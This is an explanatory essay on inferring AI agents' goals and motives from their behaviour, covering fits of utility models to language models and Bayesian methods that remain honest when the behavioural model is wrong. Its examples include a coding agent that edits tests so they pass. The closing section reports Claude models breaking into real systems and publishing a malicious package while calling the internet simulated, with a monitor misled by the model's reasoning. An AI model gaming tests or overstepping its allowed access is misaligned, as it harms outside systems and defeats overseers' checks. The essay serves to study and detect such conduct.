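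The inferred values correlated with the targets at 0.92 in the collective-risk game, 0.89 in the public goods game and 0.87 in the common-pool game. The method recognised extreme instructions well, giving average estimates of −0.988 and 0.982 for personas with inequality weights of −1 and 1. It was much worse with intermediate ones, giving almost the same average estimates, 0.471 and 0.484, for personas with money weights of one third and one half. The high correlations therefore show that the method recovers an agent's broad priorities, but they don't show that it measures how strongly the agent holds them.

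Some of the disagreement may come from the targets. A persona that cares "strongly" about both money and the environment has a target of one half for each, but that target depends on how many tokens the researchers treat as equivalent to one unit of environmental benefit. The language model could reasonably have interpreted the persona's description differently.

### Generous answers and selfish play

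The same language models also took 15 tests in which they made one-off choices, such as how to divide tokens with another person. Economists and psychologists developed most of these tests for people. Abels and colleagues fitted the same utility function to the answers but kept only precision and lapses as errors, because these choices had no later rounds.

Without a persona, all three language models seemed to weight another person's money about as much as their own in the tests, but their inferred altruism was close to zero in the games. They also gave the environment less weight in the games. Inequality mattered little in either setting.

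Poor planning can't fully explain the difference. Abels and colleagues used the parameters from the tests to predict choices in the last round of each game, when there was nothing left to plan for. The language models still earned more for themselves than predicted, in every game. Their partners sometimes did well too, but this is compatible with selfishness. In the collective-risk game, for example, a player who contributes enough to protect its own tokens also protects the partner's.

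The way researchers ask can also change the result. *Mind the Gap* (2026) compared the values that language models endorse in the abstract with their choices in concrete situations. Allowing neutral answers to the abstract questions made the two rankings agree much better. When the researchers also allowed neutral answers in the concrete situations, many models often chose them, and the correlation between the rankings fell to around zero or below. A gap between two settings may therefore partly reflect which answers were available.

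Zhou and Ackerman found a similar gap between a language model's preference rankings and the quality of its writing. To predict how an agent will act in a game, an observer should therefore trust its behaviour in other games more than its answers to a questionnaire.

### Predicting new choices

To test the PBM, Abels and colleagues fitted it to three quarters of the scenarios in a game and predicted choices in the rest. They compared it with simpler versions on six measures, including how often the action predicted as most probable was the one chosen and how well the predicted probabilities matched the actual frequencies. A version that kept the persona's target weights and fitted only the errors predicted worse than the PBM on all six measures in every game. A version that fitted the weights but assumed near-perfect play was worse on most measures.

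This is good evidence that both parts of the model help describe behaviour. But as Abels and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't establish that the method correctly separates preferences from errors, because different ways of separating them can predict the same choices.

They then used the parameters fitted in one game to predict choices in another, without refitting, and compared the results with those of a perfect planner that had the persona's target weights. In most cases, the transferred parameters predicted the chosen action at least as accurately as the planner did. They were slightly less accurate for Qwen in the common-pool game and for Muse when transferred from the common-pool game to the public goods game. Parameters from the collective-risk game transferred best, perhaps because that game has features of both the others.

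The transferred parameters also gave much higher probabilities than the perfect planner to the actions the language models took, but this comparison exaggerates their advantage. The perfect planner gives almost no probability to any action except the one it ranks highest, so it is penalised heavily whenever the language model does something else. The transferred parameters also included the decision errors as well as the preference weights, so the transfer's success is only partly evidence of stable preferences.

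### One instruction and three different weights

One persona cares only about the environment, so its target for n is 1. The average estimate across the three language models was 0.88 in the public goods game, 0.99 in the collective-risk game and 0.42 in the common-pool game. The tests gave 0.95.

The choice of units can't explain the differences here, because an agent that places no value on money or inequality has n = 1 whatever the size of an environmental unit. The differences are also larger than they look. If the rest of the weight is on money, a player with n = 0.99 would give up 99 tokens for one unit of environmental benefit, and a player with n = 0.42 would give up 0.7.

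Abels and colleagues plot a 95 per cent interval for each estimate but don't tabulate the intervals, so readers can't tell from the published numbers whether they overlap. The averages do show that at least one language model's estimates for the two games are more than 0.53 apart. No weight can exceed 1, so an average of 0.985 in the collective-risk game means that all three models had estimates of at least 0.955 (before allowing for rounding). The average in the common-pool game is 0.423, so at least one model had an estimate no higher than that. That model's two intervals could overlap only if one of them extended more than a quarter of the scale from its estimate.

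Each interval describes how precisely the choices in one game determine the weight, assuming that the PBM is correct and the weight is fixed. More scenarios from the same game narrow the interval but contain no information about how the weight would change in a different game. Abels and colleagues fit the games separately, so no parameter represents that change. Intervals from different games could therefore fail to overlap even if each was calculated correctly.

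The standard deviation of the three averages, 0.30, gives a rough idea of how much the games differ. Suppose the posterior within each game has a standard deviation of 0.02. A prediction for a fourth game then has a standard deviation of √(0.30² + 0.02²), which is still about 0.30. Collecting ten times as many scenarios in the same three games would barely improve that prediction. Three games are also too few to estimate the variation between games with any confidence.

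The language model may really value the environment less in the common-pool game, or it may misjudge how its choices affect the stock. The game may also be worse at revealing how much weight the model gives the environment. If the stock is full and regrows by 10 units per round, the players can take up to 10 and the stock will still refill completely, so an agent that cares only about the environment has no reason to prefer taking nothing. Abels and colleagues leave these possibilities open.

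### Ten answers to the same question

Repeated answers can also make the intervals too narrow. For each fit, Abels and colleagues ran 100 of the scenarios ten times and the other 400 once, so 1,000 of the 1,400 games come from a fifth of the scenarios. Their likelihood counts every answer as separate evidence.

The repeats help estimate β and ε because they show how much the language model's choices vary when nothing else changes. They provide less evidence about preferences, for the same reason that a coding agent's log provides less evidence if the agent makes one decision and repeats it for several tasks.

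A language model might likewise misread the rules of one scenario in the same way each time. If such quirks account for half of the variation that the PBM leaves unexplained, the usual formula for grouped data implies that the 1,400 games contain as much information about the weights as about 330 independent ones, and the intervals should be about twice as wide. Running each of the 500 scenarios once would have been better for this purpose, because no scenario would count ten times as much as another. The true share is unknown, so this calculation shows only how large the effect could be.

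The prediction tests largely avoid this problem. Abels and colleagues kept all the repeats of a scenario together when they split the data, and they resampled whole scenarios to calculate each comparison's uncertainty. The tests still can't reveal sensitivity to wording, because each game had only one description and each persona only one text.

### Honesty and kindness about a bad cake

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, fitted an existing model of polite speech. In one of their scenarios, someone asks what a speaker thought of a cake, and the speaker privately gives it between one and five stars. The language model chooses among eight replies, which are four descriptions and their negations, such as "amazing" and "not amazing". The cognitive model gives each reply a probability

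P(reply) ∝ exp(α[w₁ × information + w₂ × kindness + w₃ × image])

where α is the precision. Information is the log probability that a listener would infer the right number of stars, and kindness is the number of stars the listener would expect. Image measures how well the reply conveys the balance of honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to be seen to have. A further parameter, φ, describes that balance and runs from 0 for kindness to 1 for honesty.

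Suppose that, for a one-star cake, "terrible" gives the listener a 90 per cent chance of inferring one star and an expected rating of 1.1, while "not amazing" gives a 30 per cent chance and an expected rating of 2.4. If the weight on image is zero and the other two weights add up to 1, the speaker prefers "terrible" only if the weight on information is above 0.54.

Murthy and colleagues sampled a posterior over the weights, φ and α, using a uniform prior. They also asked the language models separately whether each description fitted each rating. This helps because a language model that calls a one-star cake "not amazing" may be trying to be kind, or may think the phrase is accurate.

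The language models came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which have all since released much stronger ones. Telling the language models to be informative or to make someone feel good shifted the parameters in the expected directions, and by more than the same goals did in people. Versions that reasoned before answering had a φ about 0.2 higher, meaning they tried to appear more honest. When told to make someone feel good, the language models mainly increased the weight on image rather than kindness. Murthy and colleagues interpret this as a sign of sycophancy, but had not yet tried the method on a language model trained to be sycophantic.

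The fitted parameters had about half the prediction error of randomly chosen ones on held-out answers. Random parameters are a weak baseline. The held-out answers also came from the same kinds of scenario as the answers used for fitting, so the test doesn't show that the weights apply in other conversations. Murthy and colleagues also warn that the goals in a model of human politeness may not be the ones that best describe a language model.

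### An employee who never works

In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) compared people and language models in a game between an employee and an employer. In each of 150 rounds, the employee worked or shirked while the employer decided whether to inspect. Shirking benefited the employee only when the employer did not inspect. The employer was a program that adapted to the employee's choices.

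The researchers fitted four models of the employee. In the simplest, the employee works with a fixed probability and learns nothing. In reinforcement learning, the employee learns only from its own rewards. In fictitious play, it tracks how often the employer inspects, and in influence play it also considers how its own choices affect what the employer expects.

Influence play fitted the 67 people best, and its parameters were related to their behaviour as expected. For example, people who gave more weight to the employer's expectations switched between working and shirking more often and earned more. These relationships were weaker and less consistent among the language models. Each group of 50 or 100 artificial "participants" was one language model run repeatedly with the same prompt, which is more like repeated sessions with one person than a sample of different people. Their fitted parameters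 therefore hardly differed, and Sohail and colleagues conclude that the relationships can be interpreted only for people.

They also checked whether the best-fitting model could reproduce the behaviour it was fitted to, by letting it play the game by itself and comparing its rate of working with that of the real players. The third column below shows the typical (geometric mean) probability that the model gave to each real choice, calculated from their published fit scores.

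| Player | Best-fitting model | Probability given to each real choice | Worked, real players | Worked, simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Influence play | 0.54 | 34% | 35% |
| GPT-5 | Influence play | 0.57 | 34% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 | Reinforcement learning | 0.84 | 5% | 59% |
| DeepSeek | Reinforcement learning | 0.95 | 1% | 66% |

The model of DeepSeek has an excellent score on the usual measure of fit, but in simulation it works two thirds of the time, while the real DeepSeek almost never works. The model of people scores barely better than a coin toss, yet its simulated choices resemble the real ones. The fit score measures how well a model predicts the next choice given all the real choices so far. DeepSeek nearly always shirked, so its next choice was easy to predict. When the simulation ran on its own past choices instead, it drifted towards working. The fixed-probability model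 would have matched the real rate almost automatically, but it had done worse in the model comparison.

Passing this check on one statistic isn't enough either. The simulated GPT-5 worked about as often as the real one, but it changed its choice in 43 per cent of rounds, while the real one did so in 53 per cent.

When the researchers prompted DeepSeek to predict the employer's move before choosing, fictitious play became the best fit and the simulation came much closer to the real behaviour. Similarly, the best fit for GPT-4.1 changed from reinforcement learning to influence play. Fictitious play means predicting the other player's move and responding to it, so the prompt may have given DeepSeek the strategy that the researchers then inferred from its choices.

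The best description of DeepSeek depended on the game as well as the prompt. With the ordinary prompt, DeepSeek in the employee role was best described as a learner that ignores its opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, it was best described as a player that works out how many steps ahead its opponent is thinking. An observer with data from only one of these games would have had no reason to expect the other result.

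## Reporting uncertainty when the model of the agent may be wrong

The best-fitting model of DeepSeek predicted nearly every choice in the employee game, but when the model played by itself, it behaved quite unlike DeepSeek. An observer who reports a probability for an agent's goal has to allow for errors like this in the model of the agent. If a neural network computed the posterior, a wrong model can also make that computation inaccurate.

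### The simulation gap

Neural posterior estimation (NPE) trains a network on simulated logs. A simulation gap is a difference between those logs and the real one. Suppose the network trains on 10,000 simulated logs of 100 hard tasks each. Half come from coding agents that want working programs (W) and half from agents that want only to pass the tests (T), all with β = 1. The W agents edit the test on about 27 of the 100 tasks, and the T agents on about 73. A training set like this would contain, on average, fewer than one log with between 45 and 55 edits.

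If a real agent then edits exactly 50 times, Bayes' rule leaves the odds even, because the evidence from the repairs and the edits cancels. But almost no training log resembled this one, so training did little to determine the network's answer. If the input were a single count, the answer would probably still fall somewhere sensible between the two goals. A full log, however, has thousands of features and can differ from every simulation in many of them at once.

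Kühmichel and colleagues explain that a converged Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) sampler returns the posterior of the assumed model, however badly that model describes reality. *Simulation-based Criticism of Complex Biological Models with Neural Evidence Estimation* (2026) calls the resulting estimate wrong yet interpretable, because with enough data it approaches the model's best-fitting parameters. Under a simulation gap, a neural network's output may instead reflect its architecture and training data, in which case it isn't the Bayesian posterior of any model.

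In *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks* (2024), Schmitt, Bürkner and colleagues measured this extra error. Their group develops BayesFlow, the software used in the study of mental speed. They trained a network on a diffusion model with five parameters, then gave it simulated data in which a tenth of the response times were of kinds the model didn't allow for: fast guesses, very slow responses like those caused by mind wandering, or a mixture of both. For 100 data sets of each kind, they compared the network's posterior with the one Stan computed from the same model by MCMC.

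They measured the difference between two distributions P and Q by the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = average κ(x, x′) + average κ(y, y′) − 2 × average κ(x, y)

Here x and x′ are draws from P, y and y′ are draws from Q, and κ is large when two points are close together. If P and Q are the same, points are as similar across the two sets as within them, so the terms cancel.

| Data given to the network | Distance between the network's posterior and Stan's | Distance between the data's summaries and simulated ones |
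|---|---|---|
| No contamination | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Slow responses | 0.55 | 1.18 |
| Fast and slow responses | 1.90 | 2.33 |
| Fast guesses | 2.66 | 2.68 |

The middle column shows how far the network's posterior was from the one its own model implies. It doesn't show how far either posterior was from the truth, because Stan also used the wrong model.

The prior matters more for a network than for a sampler because it also determines which examples the network is trained on. Exact Bayesian inference can overcome a poor prior with enough data, but Schmitt and colleagues found that a wrong prior damaged the network's posterior just as a wrong simulator did.

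### Comparing real data with the simulations

The last column of the table suggests a warning system. Schmitt and colleagues add a term to the training loss that pushes the learned summaries of simulated data towards a standard bell curve. After training, they use the same network to summarise the real data and compute the MMD between those summaries and the summaries of fresh simulations. To set a threshold, they repeat the calculation with simulated data in place of the real data, and flag any distance that fewer than 5 per cent of the simulations exceed. They don't need to know what is wrong with the model to run this check.

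Schmitt and colleagues tried the test on a model of the early COVID-19 epidemic in Germany, using data generated from three altered versions of the model. With five time series from an altered version, the test flagged the problem almost every time. With only one, it flagged data from a version without public-health interventions 99.8 per cent of the time, but data from a version without a "carrier" stage of infection only 63 per cent of the time. The real German data passed, and Schmitt and colleagues concluded that the model was well specified for that period. That conclusion is too strong, because they had only one real time series, which would still have passed more than a third of the time if the carrier stage didn't exist. For the same reason, an investigator with only one log from a coding agent can't conclude from a pass that the model of the agent is well specified.

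The test also depends on what the summaries retain. In a simple problem with two unknown averages, two summaries are enough to estimate both. A network with two summaries failed to detect that the data varied more than the model assumed. A network with four detected it, but the extra variability distorted its posterior more. Details that aren't needed to infer the parameters can reveal that the model is wrong, but they also give the network more unfamiliar input, which can distort the posterior.

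A larger distance also does not always mean a larger error. A flag is therefore a good reason to distrust a posterior, but the size of the distance is a poor guide to how much to distrust it. In an experiment on handwritten digits, the network inferred the style of the writing and was also given the digit's label. It had trained only on the digits 0 to 4, in a narrow range of styles. Extreme styles of those digits had a distance of 0.165 and a typical error of 0.896. The digit 9 had a far larger distance, 2.470, but a smaller typical error, 0.693.

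### A wrong goal that predicts well

In a posterior predictive check, the observer draws goals and other parameters from the posterior, simulates an agent with each draw, and checks whether the real log is typical of the simulated ones. *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026) recommends these checks because, unlike calibration tests, they work on real observations. A failure can mean that either the simulator or the network is wrong, but the check doesn't show which. *Machine Learning Techniques for Astrophysics and Cosmology* (2026) warns that the checks can take a lot of computing because the simulator has to run again for every draw. Schmitt and colleagues add that a network under a simulation gap can return a posterior that looks legitimate, so they prefer to test the summaries before computing a posterior.

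A predictive check would catch the observer's mistake about the coding agent that has goal W and a habit of switching off tests. The agent's 60 edits in 100 tasks made the observer almost certain that its goal was T. But agents with goal T and β = 1 make 60 or fewer edits in only about three of every thousand 100-task logs, so something is wrong with the model.

If β is allowed to vary, the model can pass the check with the wrong goal. With β = 0.41, T predicts edits in 60 per cent of tasks, exactly the rate in the log. The model would also pass a comparison of summaries if the simulated agents' range of β included 0.41. All these methods compare predicted actions with observed ones, so they can't detect a wrong goal that predicts the observed actions well. For the same reason, they can't distinguish W from a desire for the reviewer's approval (R) when a reviewer checks every task.

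### Allowing for more kinds of agent

An observer who suspects habits can include them in the model. Suppose that the agent acts out of habit on an unknown share of the tasks and follows the Boltzmann rule with β = 1 on the rest, and that every share from 0 to 1 is equally likely. If the observer considers only a habit of editing, the 60 edits favour W by about 190 to 1. If the observer considers a habit of repairing equally plausible, the odds are almost exactly even, because T with a habit of repairing explains the log as well as W with a habit of editing.

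The wider model removes the false certainty, but it also prevents the observer from drawing a conclusion unless they know which habits the agent is likely to have. They would have to learn this from another source, such as the agent's training data or its behaviour on tasks where editing serves no goal.

When nobody knows how the model of the agent is wrong, Kühmichel and colleagues suggest adding random outliers to the simulations, so that the network learns to give outliers less weight. This reduces accuracy somewhat on clean data. It would help if a coding agent occasionally deleted the wrong folder, but not if the agent had a habit that affected half its tasks.

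Each addition also requires new simulations and more training. In *Adapting Neural Posterior Estimators for Simulation-Based Inference in Agent-Based Models*, Zhang, Li and Tang (2026) try to reduce this work by continuing to train the old network on a limited number of simulations from the new model. This recovered the main features of the new posterior in several economic models, though none of their four ways of updating the network was consistently the most accurate. The method needs a simulator of the new behaviour, so it only helps once somebody knows what the old model was missing.

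### Giving the actions less weight

Another option is to keep the model but trust it less. A tempered posterior raises the likelihood to a power ω between 0 and 1:

P(g | actions) ∝ P(g) × P(actions | g)^ω

With ω = ½, the coding agent's six repairs and two edits multiply the odds of W against T by e², or 7.4, instead of e⁴, so P(W) falls from 0.98 to 0.88. Halving β would have the same effect for these two goals.

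The number ½ is arbitrary. Syring and Martin propose choosing ω so that credible regions contain the true value with the stated probability, such as 95 per cent. Since the true value is unknown, they use the estimate from the full data in its place. They draw many new data sets from the real one, with replacement, compute a credible region for each, and count how often these regions contain that estimate. If 95 per cent regions contain it less than 95 per cent of the time, they lower ω and try again. In the example where the real variance is nine times the assumed one, the right ω is 1/9.

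With 100 observations and 200 resampled data sets, this took less than five seconds for a simple regression. It would take far longer if each posterior required solving thousands of planning problems. The method also assumes independent observations, so if a coding agent makes one decision and repeats it for four tasks, the observer would have to resample the tasks in groups of four. Schmitt and colleagues point out that NPE provides no likelihood formula to raise to a power.

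More seriously, tempering only widens a posterior and doesn't move it. Syring and Martin require the posterior to settle on the right value as data accumulate. For the agent with the habit, it settles on T, the wrong goal, and a power of ½ still leaves odds of about 22,000 to 1 in favour of T. A single power also stretches the posterior equally in every direction, so when the assumed shape is wrong, the corrected regions are too wide in some directions.

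### Reporting a set of goals

An observer who doesn't trust any formula for the agent's mistakes can stop assigning probabilities. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, assume only a limit on how badly the agent performs. A reward function stays in the feasible set if, according to that reward, the agent's behaviour falls short of the best possible by no more than a declared amount ε:

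best achievable reward − agent's reward ≤ ε

Suppose that in each of the coding agent's tasks, the better action is worth 1 unit more than the other. An agent that edits a quarter of the time loses an average of 0.25 units per task if its goal is W, and 0.75 if its goal is T. If the observer declares that the agent loses at most 0.5, only W remains of these two goals. A limit of 0.8 leaves both. A limit of 0.2 leaves neither, so the limit or the list of goals is wrong. R remains whenever W does, so a reader of the report would see at once that the log can't be used to tell them apart.

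If the declared limits are correct, the true reward is always in the set. Each new demonstrator adds a condition, so the set can only shrink or stay the same. Kim and colleagues tested this in a 20 × 20 grid with 20 shortcut portals, where each simulated demonstrator knew about only one portal. They chose one reward from the set and measured how far the truly best policy fell short of optimal under that reward. The shortfall dropped from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with 20. With a method based on the Boltzmann rule, it dropped only from 0.564 to 0.550, because the method treated the demonstrators' shared ignorance of most portals as a preference.

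In a second experiment, they trained a reward model based on the small language model Qwen2.5-1.5B. The demonstrators solved arithmetic problems with five software tools, and each could use only one tool correctly. The learned reward was higher for a correct solution than for a nearly correct one 70 per cent of the time on average, compared with 32 per cent for the Boltzmann-type method. Both experiments show that the limits are informative. But they test one reward chosen from the set, so they don't show how well the whole set would serve as a report.

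The inference now depends on the limit ε much as it depended on β before. For the agent with the habit, W implies a loss of 0.6 per task and T a loss of 0.4, so an observer who sets the limit at 0.5 excludes W, the true goal. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the limits may be unknown and suggest starting with generous ones and tightening them while watching the results. The set always contains a reward that values everything equally, and it doesn't show which of its members are more probable.

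### Testing the method on agents with known goals

The track record of any method the observer uses is informative. In *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Trinh, Chen and Brown, 2024), a robot has to decide whether it has seen enough demonstrations. It draws reward functions from its posterior, calculates how much its current policy would lose under each, and reports a bound that 90, 95 or 99 per cent of those losses fall below. In small grids where the researchers knew the true reward, the true loss was below the bound in almost every case. But the simulated demonstrators always chose the best action, so these results don't show how well the bounds would hold for a demonstrator with unexpected habits.

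Testing the observer on real trained AI agents whose goals the researchers know would be more useful than checking calibration inside the simulator, because it would expose errors in the behavioural model. For example, if agents act with β = 0.25, the test would show that an observer who assumes β = 2 is confident of the wrong goal in 24 per cent of eight-task logs.

Such a test needs many agents. An observer would need about 150 agents without a single error to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that statements made at a probability of 0.98 are wrong no more than 2 per cent of the time. Any errors would raise that number. Each agent also needs a reliable label for its goal. Researchers can get one by planting the goal, but accuracy on planted goals is useful evidence only if the agent under investigation resembles the agents in the test.

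### What an honest report contains

An honest posterior is reported with its assumptions, and the probabilities it assigns to statements match how often such statements are true of the agents actually observed. Without a track record, an observer can't show that the probabilities match, but can still give readers what they need to judge them. This is what a report on the coding agent's six repairs and two edits might contain if a reviewer checked all eight tasks.

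| Part of the report | Coding agent |
|---|---|
| Candidate goals | W, R, T and "something else" |
| Prior | W 22.5%, R 22.5%, T 45%, something else 10% |
| Behavioural model | Boltzmann rule with β = 1; for something else, any repair rate is equally likely |
| Posterior | W or R 0.91, T 0.02, something else 0.07 |
| Probability of W or R under other assumptions | 0.66 if β = 0.25; 0.88 if β = 2; 0.75 if something else starts at 30% |
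| Goals the log can't separate | W and R |
| Record on agents with known goals | None |
| Predicted repair rate | 72% on reviewed tasks; about 50% if the agent believes nobody will review the task |

The entry for "something else" is the hardest to justify, because nobody can calculate what an unlisted goal predicts. Treating every repair rate as equally likely is a stand-in for that prediction. It still keeps the listed goals from sharing all the probability, and the probability of "something else" rises when none of the listed goals fits the log.

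The row of alternative assumptions is more informative than the posterior alone because it shows that a claim of 0.91 depends on β. Producing it usually requires repeating the whole inference for every assumption. Kühmichel and colleagues describe a method that needs less computation, in which the network receives the assumption as an additional input during training. The observer can then change the width of the prior or the behavioural model and get the new posterior without retraining.

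The predictions make it possible to check a claim about goals. They also show why failing to separate W from R matters in practice. With the same values for approval and effort as before, the two goals imply opposite tendencies on unreviewed tasks, so the overall prediction for those tasks is close to 50/50.

### Anthropic's assessment of four incidents

Developers have begun to publish assessments of why their models did something harmful. In September 2026, Anthropic released *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems. The models were doing exercises that required them to find a secret on a target machine. According to their instructions, they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it to them.

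In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. Throughout, the model wrote that the internet it was using was simulated. The assessment considers whether the model sincerely believed this. It concludes that the model's reasoning was biased towards a conclusion that let it continue, and that its behaviour was reckless. The assessment also looks for goals beyond the exercise and attempts to hide evidence, and reports no evidence of either.

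Actions alone would not have distinguished these explanations, so the investigators also read the model's written reasoning, interrupted the recorded run with questions, and examined the model's internal activity. When they showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence on its own, the copies judged that 79 per cent of the pieces came from real systems. During the incident, the model had described only 1 per cent that way. The model could therefore recognise the evidence, but something about the context changed how the model interpreted it.

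The investigators also edited the record and reran the model from that point, which is close to testing an agent in a situation where two explanations predict different actions. At one decision, Mythos 5 wrote that the target might be real in about 11 per cent of runs, and in about 88 per cent when the signs that the internet was real were stronger. It went on acting outside the exercise in about 45 per cent of runs in both cases. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route, and in 22 per cent of those runs it looked for a simulated place to upload it instead.

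In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company. Adding proof of this barely changed how often it engaged with the target, which stayed at about two thirds of runs. A banner forbidding access cut this to 23 per cent, and a direct note from the operator cut it to zero. This is good evidence that its actions depended on whether it thought it had permission, though the edited records may not reproduce the original conditions exactly.

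Rerunning the agent also showed that a single log can be misleading. In a third incident, an internal research model stopped its attack when it recognised a real company's name, which looks like concern for outsiders. When the investigators reran the model from that point, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of runs.

More evidence didn't always help. One of Anthropic's automated monitors flagged about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning and about 50 per cent when it could not, because the reasoning led it to treat nothing as real. Anthropic's first report on the incidents, in July 2026, relied on the same reasoning to suggest that the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. Anthropic withdrew that explanation in its September assessment because what the model said it believed was not enough to support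 so strong a claim.

The assessment gives many percentages for behaviour but no probabilities for motives. It expresses confidence in words, for example by saying that the internal evidence "weakly" suggests a mismatch with the model's statements. It also uses a table colour-coded from green to red, which it describes as subjective. It lists each method's weaknesses, identifies the methods the investigators trust most, and acknowledges that the investigators sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant.

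Compared with the report on the coding agent, this one lists explanations and shows how the model's behaviour changed with the evidence and the wording of questions. It has no prior or explicit behavioural model, but it does make a kind of prediction by recreating the situation in simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 per cent of 150 runs, compared with about a third for two newer models. But the models took these actions only when they had concluded that something about the situation was fake. Because they were right about this in the simulation, the investigators are cautious about applying the rates to real systems.

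The assessment also doesn't report how often these methods identify the right motive in models whose motives are known. It comes closest with a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in its tasks. In a simulation, that version attacked another company in 38 per cent of runs, and none of the ordinary models did. This supports a link between the training and the behaviour, but it doesn't test whether the investigators could have inferred the motive without knowing about the training.

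Without such a record, a precise probability for each motive would have been hard to defend. However, nobody can score a judgment expressed only in words. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate the incidents independently, and it could reach a different conclusion without showing that "weakly" was the wrong word.
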